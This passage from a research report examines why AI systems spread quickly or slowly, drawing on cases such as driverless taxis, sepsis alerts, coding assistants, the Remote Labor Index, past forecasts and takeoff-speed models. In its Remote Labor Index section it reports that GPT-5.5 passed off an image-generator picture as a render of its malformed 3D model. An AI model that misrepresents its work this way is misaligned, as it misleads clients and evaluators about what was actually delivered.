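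When several obstacles act at once, there may be no single decisive one. MYCIN took half an hour to use, had no link to hospital records and left it unclear who was liable. If each of these alone was enough to keep it off the wards, fixing only one would have changed nothing. A hospital that tested the fixes one at a time would have wrongly concluded that none of the obstacles mattered.

### Comparing similar products

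Rethink and Universal Robots sold cobots to the same kind of factory, and Numatic sold both companies' robots but far more of Universal's. Weak demand for cobots, safety rules and customers' caution about robots in general would have hurt both companies, so they cannot explain the gap. Customers' reactions to the demonstrations point mainly to a difference in precision.

Waymo and Cruise both ran driverless cars in San Francisco under the same state regulators, and both had rich parent companies. California suspended Cruise and later let Waymo expand, so general hostility to driverless cars cannot explain why Cruise closed. Cruise had a worse crash record and was less candid with officials, and its owner stopped funding it. Comparing the two companies cannot separate these causes, which may have reinforced one another. Chance also played a part, since a human driver caused the first collision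 in the accident that preceded Cruise's suspension.

Matching also hides any obstacle that both companies faced. Rare situations on the road delayed both Waymo and Cruise, so comparing them reveals almost nothing about why neither had a public driverless service before 2020. To explain that delay, it is more useful to compare one company before and after a change, such as Waymo before and after Arizona allowed driverless cars.

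Epic's two versions make a closer comparison than either pair of companies, because the old version kept scoring the same patients in the background while the new one sent the alerts. The old version's area under the curve was between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version's was higher in all four health systems. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that the live alerts may have changed how doctors ordered tests and antibiotics, which would affect who counted as having sepsis and could make the new version look better. But the number of sepsis cases hardly changed, so this probably explains little of the gap. Better software therefore removed much of the technical obstacle, though the study was not designed to test whether fewer patients died.

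## Do today's general-purpose AI systems meet the same obstacles?

Epic's sepsis model and most of the other systems in the four cases each did only one job. *General-purpose AI* systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, can attempt a wide range of tasks from a written request. People have adopted them very quickly for some work. But in programming, where researchers have measured the results most closely, much of the gain disappears before it reaches customers, partly because people still have to check what the AI produces.

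### Where AI spread quickly

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week in early 2026, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did. By December, chat assistants had more than a billion users.

Programmers took up AI especially fast. By the end of 2024, they were writing about a third of new software functions in the United States with its help, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2026 survey in which more than 70 percent of developers said they used AI every day.

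Social networks automated much of the routine work of content moderation before chat assistants existed. Facebook reported that, of the hate speech it removed in the last quarter of 2020, its software found 97 percent before any user complained. That figure leaves out hate speech that nobody caught.

In all three uses, most errors do little harm to whoever chose the system. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, a user can throw away a bad draft, and a social network can restore a post after an appeal. The systems also work over the internet on equipment people already have, and nobody needs a licence to use them. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) adds that people can use AI by typing or speaking, without special training.

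| System | Are most errors cheap? | Is the output easy to check? | Does it run on existing equipment? | Is it free of licensing rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistants | Usually | Often, by running the program | Yes | Yes |
| Chat assistants | Usually | Depends on the question | Yes | Yes |
| Content moderation | For the platform | Partly, through appeals | Yes | Mostly |
| AI that reads scans | No | Only by reading the scan again | Mostly | No |
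| Driverless taxis | No | No, there is too little time | No | No |

The two slower technologies lack most of these conditions. This strengthens the evidence that the conditions matter, which would be weak if it came only from the three successes. AI for radiology is one of the slower two even though it is also delivered as software, so digital delivery can't be enough by itself.

The conditions depend on the job as well as the system. The same chat assistant can suggest a birthday message or advise someone with chest pain, and a mistake matters far more in the second case. Errors that barely affect the adopter may also harm other people, as when a social network wrongly removes a user's post. Fast adoption is therefore a poor guide to whether a system does more good than harm.

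Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. They also find that these systems already benefit healthcare, education and scientific research, but at very uneven rates around the world.

The differences between sectors are just as large. In a US Census Bureau survey in the summer of 2025, about a quarter of businesses in the information sector, which includes software and publishing, used AI to produce goods or services, roughly ten times the share among hotels and restaurants, where much of the work is physical. Claude is also used heavily for programming. Appel and colleagues found that computing and mathematical tasks made up 36 percent of conversations with it in August 2025, and management tasks only 3 percent.

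### Can AI complete a freelancer's project?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI can finish a whole piece of paid work without help. It uses 240 projects, mostly collected from freelancers who had already done them for clients. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, sound editing and data analysis. The typical project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few cost more than $10,000.

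An AI agent receives the client's written brief and any files that came with it. Three human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the AI does at least as well as the professional.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5 percent, or six projects. Those six were worth $1,720 of the roughly $144,000 total, so Manus succeeded mainly on the cheaper projects. Many of the agents' failures were basic. Evaluators found that 36 percent of submissions were incomplete and 18 percent contained corrupted files. In one kind of failure, an agent produced an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes.

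The rate has risen quickly since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and Import AI (2026) gives 16.1 percent for the same update in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, or about 99 of the 240 projects, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

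Better models account for only part of this improvement. By July the Center for AI Safety was also giving each agent up to 24 hours, a computer with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised its work. But a business could provide the same support, so the higher rates are a fair measure of what AI can now do with it.

An agent that fails more than half the time may still save money. Suppose a client lets the AI try first and hires a freelancer only if it fails. On a typical $200 project, a 41.3 percent chance of success saves an average of 0.413 × $200, or about $83, so the attempt and the checking must cost less than that in total. In July the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, which would be too much for a $200 job. On a project at the average price of $633, the expected saving would be $261. These figures assume that the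 AI is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects, and that the client can wait.

Checking the work could take longer than it seems. Evaluators in the original study spent an average of 11 minutes on each submission, but they could compare it with the professional's version, which a real client would not have. For one project, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, supposedly made from its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would probably have accepted the work.

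AI checkers have so far been too lenient. The Center for AI Safety built one that matched human evaluators on older models and then used it on newer ones. The checker accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.25 percent. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help someone choose between them, but it couldn't replace a client's own inspection.

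A client would also struggle to predict which projects are safe to hand over. METR found that AI agents do worse on software tasks that take people longer, but the success rate on these freelance projects did not fall as the projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some work that would take a person hours, such as digital art, but failed at some jobs that a skilled professional does quickly, such as transcribing music.

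Even a perfect score would not show that AI could do a freelancer's whole job. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that needed conversation with the client, teamwork or physical work, and made sure that the brief and files contained enough information to finish the job. So someone had already worked out what the client wanted, much as someone had gathered the facts about each patient before MYCIN was evaluated.

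An employee also has to choose which problems deserve attention, remember what colleagues agreed last month and fix the work if it goes wrong later. This doesn't make the index a bad test, since many people earn a living from separate projects. But a firm that wanted to replace an employee would need to know how an AI handles hundreds of connected tasks, which the index doesn't test because its projects are separate.

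### More code than releases

Programming meets all the conditions for fast adoption, so any large productivity gains should show up there early. But in the best-known study, they did not. METR recruited 16 experienced developers in early 2025 to work on their own open-source projects and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer when they could use it, although they believed it had made them faster.

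That result is now mainly of historical interest. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which METR began in August 2025. Ten of the original developers took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4 percent less. Both estimates are also consistent with no effect.

But the second experiment probably missed some of the most valuable uses of AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. Others refused to take part for the same reason. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger.

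The tools have improved further since then. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody worked without AI, so this pilot shows only how much the newer model improved on the older one.

A study by He and colleagues examined a software company that ordered its staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in *pull requests*, which are code changes that a developer proposes and others review. It reached the target in ten months, as the monthly average per active developer rose from 21 to 44. The typical change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers had not just split their work into smaller pieces.

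AI may not have caused the whole increase. Output also rose in early 2026 among developers who were not recorded as using AI, for reasons He and colleagues could not identify. They conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.1. The company was unusually well placed to benefit because it had many new projects and did not limit what developers could spend on AI.

Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI, and the gain grew as they used it more. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by 44 percent in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, which is too little to distinguish from chance. Heavy users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, although this may be partly because productive developers use AI more.

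Human reviewers had trouble keeping up. The number of proposed changes tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose by only half, so each person had about twice as many to review. The share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent, while the share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19 to 84 percent.

Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, so there was no sudden drop in quality. But the share of reversed changes would not reveal code that works now and will be hard to maintain later, as XCON's rules were. Automated review may not solve the problem of volume. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed developers and found no evidence that using AI for reviews had removed their difficulty with the growing number of changes.

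In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for effects beyond the code itself, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Developers saved more changes to their code with each generation of tools, with a cumulative increase of 40 percent for autocomplete, 140 percent for interactive agents and 180 percent for agents that work alone.

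Software releases rose by only a small fraction of this increase in coding, though reports of the research differ on the exact figure. MIT Sloan reports that the extra coding led to 50 percent more projects and 30 percent more releases, while LeadDev reports 741 percent more lines of code, 65 percent more pull requests and 20 percent more releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the loss with the idea of a *weak link*. To release a program, people also have to decide what to build, review the code and test it, and writing code faster doesn't speed up those steps. They estimate that the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. A value of zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all.

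A simplified calculation shows how strong this limit is. Let A be the amount of coding and H the amount of human work on everything else, both starting at 1. If they matter equally and the elasticity is 0.25, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25. A 180 percent increase in coding makes A equal to 2.8. With H unchanged, output rises by 24 percent, which is between the two reported figures for releases. Unlimited coding would raise output by only 26 percent. But if the other work also doubled, output would rise by 127 percent.

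The equal weights are an assumption, so the exact percentages are only illustrative. They suggest that AI that only writes more code would now add very little, while AI that people could trust to review and test code would add a great deal. Releases could therefore increase suddenly once AI can handle the remaining steps that now limit them.

Releasing more software doesn't necessarily lead to more use. Demirer and colleagues found moderately more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. This is weaker evidence of a lost gain, because people have limited time for apps, and a better app might replace an older one without changing total use.

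### Do 95 percent of company pilots fail?

News stories often repeat the claim that 95 percent of companies' AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by MIT's Project NANDA, which develops technology for AI agents. The researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

The 95 percent includes many companies that never ran a pilot. According to the report, 60 percent of organisations had evaluated AI tools built for a specific business task, 20 percent had piloted one, and 5 percent had put one into successful use, so one in four of those that ran a pilot succeeded. For general-purpose chat assistants, 50 percent had run a pilot and 40 percent had put one into use, or four in five of those that ran a pilot.

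The report also used a demanding and somewhat vague definition of success. A specialised tool succeeded only if users or executives said it had caused a marked and lasting improvement in productivity or profit. A tool that saved everyone ten minutes a day could easily have counted as a failure because nobody had measured the benefit. The interviews did not cover a random sample of companies, and they took place in the first half of 2025, when AI agents were much weaker.

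A failure rate of three in four for specialised tools would still be high if the sample were representative. But many ordinary software projects also disappoint the companies that pay for them, and the report has no comparison group. Gill's survey of expert systems also lacked one.

Larger surveys give a better idea of how many people use AI, though not of how much they gain. Appel and colleagues cite a 2025 Gallup survey in which 40 percent of American employees used AI at work, twice the share in 2023. Gallup counted anyone who used it at least a few times a year, and only 8 percent used it daily.

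The Census Bureau's figure for businesses was much lower, at just under 10 percent in August 2025. The two surveys can both be right because they measure different things. The Census Bureau counts a shop with three employees as one business and a bank with 100,000 as another. It also asked only about AI used in producing goods or services. Employees may also use a chat assistant even if their employer hasn't adopted one.

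Some companies use AI far more intensively than these averages suggest. Appel and colleagues found that when businesses connected Claude directly to their own software, they handed over whole tasks in 77 percent of uses, compared with about half of ordinary conversations. At the company that He and colleagues studied, monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 the following April, though an adoption survey would have counted those developers as users in both months.

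### A new demonstration in medicine

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes how the system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, deciding what to ask and which tests to order. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

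This was a more realistic test than MYCIN's, because MAI-DxO had to request the facts it needed. The emergency cases also make it unlikely that the system is good only at diagnosing the unusual diseases that medical journals tend to publish. But generalists would normally refer a very hard case to a specialist, so the 36 percent understates how well a hospital would do.

A test on simulated cases is still a demonstration as defined at the start, and a clinic would need to know much more before relying on the system.

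| What the study has yet to show | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Whether the system avoids needless tests when nothing serious is wrong | Mammogram software sent more healthy women for further tests |
| Whether it copes with vague answers and poor examinations | The Leeds program lost accuracy when junior doctors examined the patients |
| Whether doctors who use it make better decisions | Wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists |
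| Whether staff can fit it into an appointment | A MYCIN consultation could take half an hour |
| Whether it stays accurate in other hospitals | Epic's first sepsis model did worse in some hospitals than in others |
| Who would pay for a mistake | Some malpractice insurers refuse to cover AI |
| Whether patients end up healthier | Finding more disease can also lead to unnecessary treatment |

MAI-DxO may well do better on many of these points than the older systems. For example, it can ask a follow-up question when an answer is vague, which the Leeds program could not. But even a near-perfect score on more simulated cases would not settle who is liable for a mistake or how doctors respond to wrong advice. Answering those questions requires a trial with real patients and the staff who treat them.

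### Does a general system still need rebuilding for each job?

Much of the cost Svanberg and colleagues calculated for their bakery came from building a system for a single task, and a general-purpose model avoids a large part of that expense. Fable 5 attempted floor plans, advertisements and data analysis on the Remote Labor Index without separate training for each, and within months its successor did better on the whole collection. This supports Patel's argument that better general abilities can replace many small engineering projects.

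A firm still has to give the model the right information. Appel and colleagues studied how businesses used Claude in 2025 and concluded that some firms might have to make expensive changes to their data and organisation before AI could do complex work. Newer agents can search through files by themselves, which should reduce that cost, but they cannot find decisions that nobody wrote down.

Old software may have the same problem. The company in He and colleagues' study had the same AI tools for all its code but gained much less from them on the older code. The reasons for some of that code's design may have been lost when developers left. The older code also used different technology, so the study can't show how much of the difference in gains came from missing knowledge.

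Each use also needs its own test, since a model that writes good reports may still produce a bad floor plan. A business that wants 600 successes in a row as proof of reliability needs them on its own task. General-purpose models can add to this work, because a company that uses one model for 30 jobs may have to retest all 30 when the developer releases a new version.

Regulators often require separate evidence too. The FDA authorises medical software for stated uses, so good results on X-rays would not allow a company to sell the same model for diagnosing skin cancer. A general model could make each new medical field cheaper to enter, but the company would still have to pay for the trials.

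Generality therefore helps most where little testing is necessary. Someone who wants help with a letter can try a chat assistant at almost no cost and judge the result in a minute. For the bakery, an existing model might be able to judge photographs of ingredients today. The owner would still need a camera in the right place and enough trial photographs to know how often the model misses a bad batch, but might no longer need to share the system with six other bakeries to justify its cost.

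## How accurate were the forecasts that followed demonstrations?

Someone forecasting how AI will spread can check how earlier forecasts turned out. They can't test a forecast in advance, the way the bakery's owner can try a model on a few hundred photographs before paying for it.

### Forecasts by the people building it

Mountain View Voice (2012) quoted Google co-founder Sergey Brin at the signing of a California law on testing self-driving cars. Fortune (2015) quoted Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, on how soon people could buy such a car. Zimmer wrote the 2016 essay *Lyft Co-Founder* as president of a ride-hailing company that planned its own driverless fleet. Inverse's *Tesla Autonomy Day* quotes Elon Musk from 2019, and Insurance Journal's *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026) quotes him from July 2025. Mousa quotes advice on radiologists from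 Geoffrey Hinton, a researcher who had no scanning software to sell.

| Speaker and date | Forecast | Due | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012 | People could "count on one hand the number of years" before trying a self-driving car | 2017 | Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in October 2020 | 3 years late |
| Urmson, 2015 | "My goal is for him not to need a driver's license" (of a 12-year-old son) | 2019 | Driverless taxis in Phoenix in 2020, but no such car on sale by January 2026 | 1 year late for a taxi, at least 6 for a car to buy |
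| Hinton, 2016 | "People should stop training radiologists now", since AI would do better within five years | 2021 | AI rivals radiologists on some scans, and training posts reached a record in 2025 | Open |
| Zimmer, 2016 | Driverless cars would provide "the majority of Lyft rides across the country" | 2021 | People still drive most of them | Open, 5 years overdue |
| Musk, 2019 | "next year for sure, we will have over a million robo taxis" | 2020 | Tesla had 59 in June 2026 | Open, almost 6 years overdue |
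| Musk, July 2025 | "autonomous ride-hailing in about half the population of the US" | End of 2025 | Eight cities in Texas and Florida by November 2026 | Open, almost 1 year overdue |

Forecasts of a first service were wrong by a few years, but forecasts of widespread use were much less accurate. In June 2026, Tesla's robotaxi fleet had about one car for every 17,000 that Musk had promised. Fortune (2016) reported that Zimmer expected private car ownership to "all but end" in major US cities by 2025. Even a forecast made only a few months ahead was too high. In October 2025, Musk said that Tesla would have at least 500 robotaxis in the Austin area by the end of that year, but the following June it had less than an eighth of that number in all of Texas.

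The size of Brin's error depends on what "people" and "experience" mean. His forecast was two years too cautious if Steve Mahan's solo ride in a Google car in 2015 counts. It was right if the rides given to selected passengers in Phoenix in 2017 count, and three years too optimistic if everyone there had to be able to ride, which happened in 2020. On the same day, Brin also predicted that self-driving cars would be commercially available within a decade. That was correct only if commercial availability includes taxi rides, because customers still couldn't buy a self-driving car by then.

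In January 2025, Musk similarly forecast that Tesla would launch an "unsupervised" paid service in Austin that June. The service opened on schedule, on 22 June, but it was not unsupervised, because a Tesla employee rode in every car. BNN Bloomberg's *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) reports that by July 2026 paying customers had travelled 2.5 million miles, of which 380,000, or 15 percent, were without an employee on board.

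Before the Austin launch, Musk had called Tesla's technology "a general solution that works anywhere". Tesla's executives now point out that regulations differ from city to city, but regulation can't explain the whole delay, since Texas and Florida are fairly permissive and Tesla's service there was still often limited to outlying areas. In December 2015 Musk expected complete autonomy in about two years, and in each year from 2019 to 2023 he expected something close to it within the year. A forecaster's earlier dates are worth looking up because, if they have slipped by about a year every year, the latest one is of very little use.

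These forecasts are famous partly because they failed, so they may make executives look like worse forecasters than they were. A list that Brooks has kept since 2017 is a fairer test, because he collected the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 forecasts about self-driving cars by major executives. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and Brooks judged that none had come true. He judges strictly, as his treatment of Waymo shows, but most of the 18 would have failed under a lenient standard too.

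In 2016 Hinton predicted that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten, and he advised that people stop training radiologists. The prediction now looks reasonable for screening mammograms and unproven for most other scans. The advice was bad. It takes about five years after medical school to train an American radiologist, so if programmes had stopped admitting people after 2016, the country would have had almost no new ones from 2022. At roughly a thousand posts a year, its shortage would now be about 5,000 radiologists larger. Hinton has since said that he meant only the analysis of images, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

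Two forecasts about expert systems were too optimistic by roughly a factor of ten. Forecasters predicted $4 billion in sales, and actual sales reached about a tenth of that. McDermott guessed that his XCON prototype had half the knowledge it needed, which implied a total of about 500 rules, but the program eventually had more than 6,000. He knew the program better than anyone and had no reason to exaggerate to himself, so forecasts can be this optimistic even when the forecaster isn't trying to sell anything.

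### Brooks's scorecards

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. In most, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. For a few he also gave a year by which it would happen, and for some he wrote "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

Many readers thought Rodney Brooks was too pessimistic when he made his predictions. He predicted that electric cars would not reach 30 percent of US sales before 2027, and their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent. He also predicted that a new "next big thing" in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He says large language models fulfilled this prediction in 2023, but admits that he was lucky with the date and had no idea what the new thing would be.

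That last prediction deserves more credit than most of the others because it could have failed in two ways. A "no earlier than" prediction fails only if the event comes early. Someone who had written "no earlier than 2040" beside every item would have an almost perfect record so far. Brooks's date for electric cars counts as correct, even though he now calls it probably "wildly optimistic". He did worse on predictions where he also set a latest date. In his mid-2026 update, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he concedes that weekly tourist flights to the edge of space will not begin by 2026. He also thinks that no city is likely to ban human drivers from a large area by 2031.

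Waymo is the hardest case for Rodney Brooks's forecasts. In 2018 he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. At the start of 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He did not mark the prediction wrong, because remote staff help the cars and Waymo chooses where they stop. After two dozen rides in 2025, he complained that Waymo rarely dropped him at his house.

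In the 2026 update, however, he agreed to count services with remote helpers when judging a different prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. He expected that prediction to hold even so. If such services also counted for the 2032 prediction, which his table still lists as open, it would depend entirely on the complaint about where the cars stop, a small difference from an ordinary taxi. The objection about helpers has also weakened. In January 2026 he wrote that cars were believed to need help every few miles, but the California filings that Hubbard analysed show a stop for remote help about every 200 miles. The two figures may not count the same events.

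The prediction about 50 cities is less safe than Brooks suggests. He expected Waymo to go from five cities to ten in 2026 and thought it could not then quintuple in a year. But Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, counted 14 in September, and there are now 15. If Waymo tripled again in 2027, it would reach 45, five short of 50, and Brooks would be right. Waymo itself groups its cities into 13 areas, and by that count, repeating its 2026 growth would take it to only about 34. The outcome could also depend on whether suburbs such as Mesa and Chandler count separately, since they are among the 100 biggest cities but Waymo serves them as part of Phoenix.

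Waymo seems to expect fast growth. In *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, Stumpf relays a report that the company wants five times as many cars as it had in October 2026. But its ridership growth has slowed, and in November it again suspended the freeway rides it had resumed in the summer. Brooks will therefore probably still be right, though narrowly enough that his confidence in mid-2026 was premature.

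### What surveys and panels asked

Surveys of researchers avoid relying on people who are promoting their own products, but most cover only what machines will be able to do. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences. The typical forecast was that AI would write a good high-school essay by 2026 and drive a truck better than a person by 2027. The truck forecast is not yet due. Aurora ran trucks without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025, but it soon put an observer back in the cab. Grace and colleagues did not ask how many trucks would drive themselves, so the forecast could prove correct even if few do.

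Grace and colleagues repeated the survey with 2,778 researchers in 2023. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, give the median dates as 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. They say the second date is later because full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability.

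The 69-year gap between the survey's forecasts for tasks and for occupations mostly reflects how the questions were worded, not how long deployment takes. Both questions came with the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption," and a machine that could do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every occupation too. The forecasts are also unstable. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations moved 48 years earlier.

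In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of more than 300 experts what share of US ride-hailing trips would be in autonomous vehicles. The median forecast was 20 percent by 2030, compared with an actual share of about 0.3 percent at the end of 2024.

Waymo's weekly rides have since risen from about 150,000 to more than 500,000, so the share is probably near 1 percent. Reaching 20 percent in four years would require doubling slightly more than once a year, but Waymo's most recent doubling took about 28 months. Tesla or another company could make up some of the difference. On present trends, the panel's forecast looks too optimistic. It will be easy to check because the panel named a country and a share of actual trips.

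### Forecasts that were too slow

Sceptics have made large mistakes too. In a June 2020 article for The Economist, *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, Cross wrote that self-driving cars "may never arrive at all". Waymo opened to the public four months later. Cross also expected chatbots' shallow understanding to limit how useful they could become, but more than a billion people now use chat assistants. Cross noted in the same article that a program had beaten one of the world's best Go players in 2016, years or even decades before experts expected.

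Forecasters also underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics and essay writing. In August 2021, professional forecasters predicted that by the following June the best AI would solve about 13 percent of the problems in MATH, a collection of questions from school competitions. The best AI solved 50 percent. In a 2022 tournament, AI specialists expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2030, and *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of predicting events, expected it in about 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Chatbots were writing competent school essays by 2023, about three years earlier than respondents to the 2016 survey had predicted.

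AI agents have improved at paid remote work faster than simple extrapolation would have predicted. On the Remote Labor Index, the best score rose from 2.5 percent in October 2025 to about 16 percent in July 2026. Extending that trend to November gives 22 percent with a straight line and 36 percent with constant percentage growth, but Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent. The agents also got more time and better tools between the first two scores, and a forecaster would have had to guess the effect of such changes.

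### Do forecasters mainly misjudge deployment?

Forecasters have sometimes misjudged capability as well as deployment, so adding some years for deployment is not enough to correct their forecasts. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the champion in a match in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In 2016 Musk planned to show a Tesla driving itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. This forecast also failed, although it was only for a demonstration and required just one successful trip.

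Recent capability forecasts have more often been too slow than too fast, at least for work that a computer can do and check by itself. Deployment forecasts were much too fast for cars and radiology, but Cross's forecast for chatbots and Brooks's for San Francisco were too slow. Whether forecasts were too fast or too slow seems to depend at least as much on the field as on whether they predicted capability or deployment. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI where mistakes do little harm and the equipment is already in place.

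Who made the forecast also matters. Most of the overconfident forecasts about cars came from executives who needed investors, while most of the cautious ones about mathematics came from people with nothing to sell. Hinton forecast both the ability of one technology and its effect on jobs, and he was more accurate about ability. He is only one person, but the difference between a first service and widespread use also suggests that ability is easier to forecast than adoption. Adding ten years to every forecast would have made Zimmer's more accurate and the one about the Mathematical Olympiad even less accurate.

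### What to ask of a forecast

Sarma and colleagues point out that forecasters of advanced AI have few resolved forecasts to judge their accuracy by. More specific wording would help, because "Robotaxis will arrive in Texas by 2028" could come true with one car and an employee in the front seat. A more useful forecast would be that by the end of 2028, cars with nobody in the front seats will provide at least 10 percent of paid ride-hailing trips in Dallas, at no more than the usual fare, and the operator will pay for any crash its car causes.

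Each condition prevents a later dispute. The share of trips distinguishes a service from a novelty, and naming Dallas rules out counting an easy suburb as a city. The price matters because a company can fill cars for a while by charging too little. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, was still giving free rides at the start of 2026. A company that accepts liability shows that it trusts its product, as the maker of IDx-DR did when it promised to pay for the program's errors. A limit on remote help would have prevented most of the argument over Brooks's scorecard.

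The forecast should also give a probability and both an earliest and a latest date, so that a sceptic's forecast can also be proved wrong. Records of actual trips, preferably a regulator's, should determine whether it was right. Zimmer's forecast was badly wrong, but it could be judged unambiguously because it specified a share of real rides, a network and a deadline.

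## What do the cases imply for how fast AI could take off?

Zimmer's forecast covered rides on one company's network, but forecasts of AI takeoff cover the whole economy. *Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI goes from doing a modest share of valuable cognitive work to doing most or all of it. Governments, firms and workers could adjust much more easily if the change took twenty years than if it took one.

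Many takeoff forecasts concern what AI could do, whether or not anyone has put it to work, so the slow adoption of driverless taxis and AI for radiology is weaker evidence for a slow takeoff than it may seem. A company could also use AI to improve AI long before hospitals or taxi passengers saw the results.

### From 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) defines takeoff speed as the time between AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably fit the AI into their work within a year if they made this a priority, and that there is enough computing capacity to replace everyone who does the tasks. Davidson estimates that AI at the 20 percent level could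 add about $10 trillion a year to world output.

The model measures the distance between the two levels in *effective compute*, which is the amount of computation that goes into training an AI system, adjusted for the quality of the algorithms. If a better algorithm needs only half the computation for the same result, effective compute doubles. For the largest training run,

effective compute = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent.

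Davidson's best guess is that AI able to do every cognitive task needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20 percent of them, though Davidson considers anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible. In a simple calculation that assumes AI doesn't help speed up progress, effective compute grows about threefold a year, so the 10,000-fold increase takes eight years. Davidson says this is roughly what would happen "if no one ever actually deployed the AIs in the real world" and only demonstrated them.

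A fuller simulation lengthens that case to about 12 years. The time falls to about five years if AI can do part of the research on software and chips and raise economic output. Much of the model's speed therefore comes from deployment, but much of that deployment is in AI research. When Davidson varied all the uncertain inputs, the median was about three years, with a 10 percent chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10 percent chance of more than 12.5.

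The size of this effect depends on the tasks AI still cannot do. If AI takes over a share x of research tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, and research goes at least 1/(1 − x) times as fast. Davidson's best guess is that unlimited AI labour would make it at most 1/(1 − x)³ times as fast. Automating half the tasks would then make research two to eight times as fast. But if AI work were as hard to substitute for human work as Demirer and colleagues found in software development, the exponent would be 4/3 and the upper limit only about 2.5 times. AI research may be less constrained than releasing an app, but the forecast is sensitive to how easily AI can substitute for people.

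Davidson's simulation assumes no delay between developing an AI and deploying it. Davidson used judgement to adjust for this and other omissions, keeping a median of three years but giving a 10 percent chance of more than 20. These figures still refer to what AI is able to do, so AI could reach the 100 percent level while many offices and hospitals worked much as before. Slow adoption in the case histories therefore does not directly contradict a fast takeoff in Davidson's sense.

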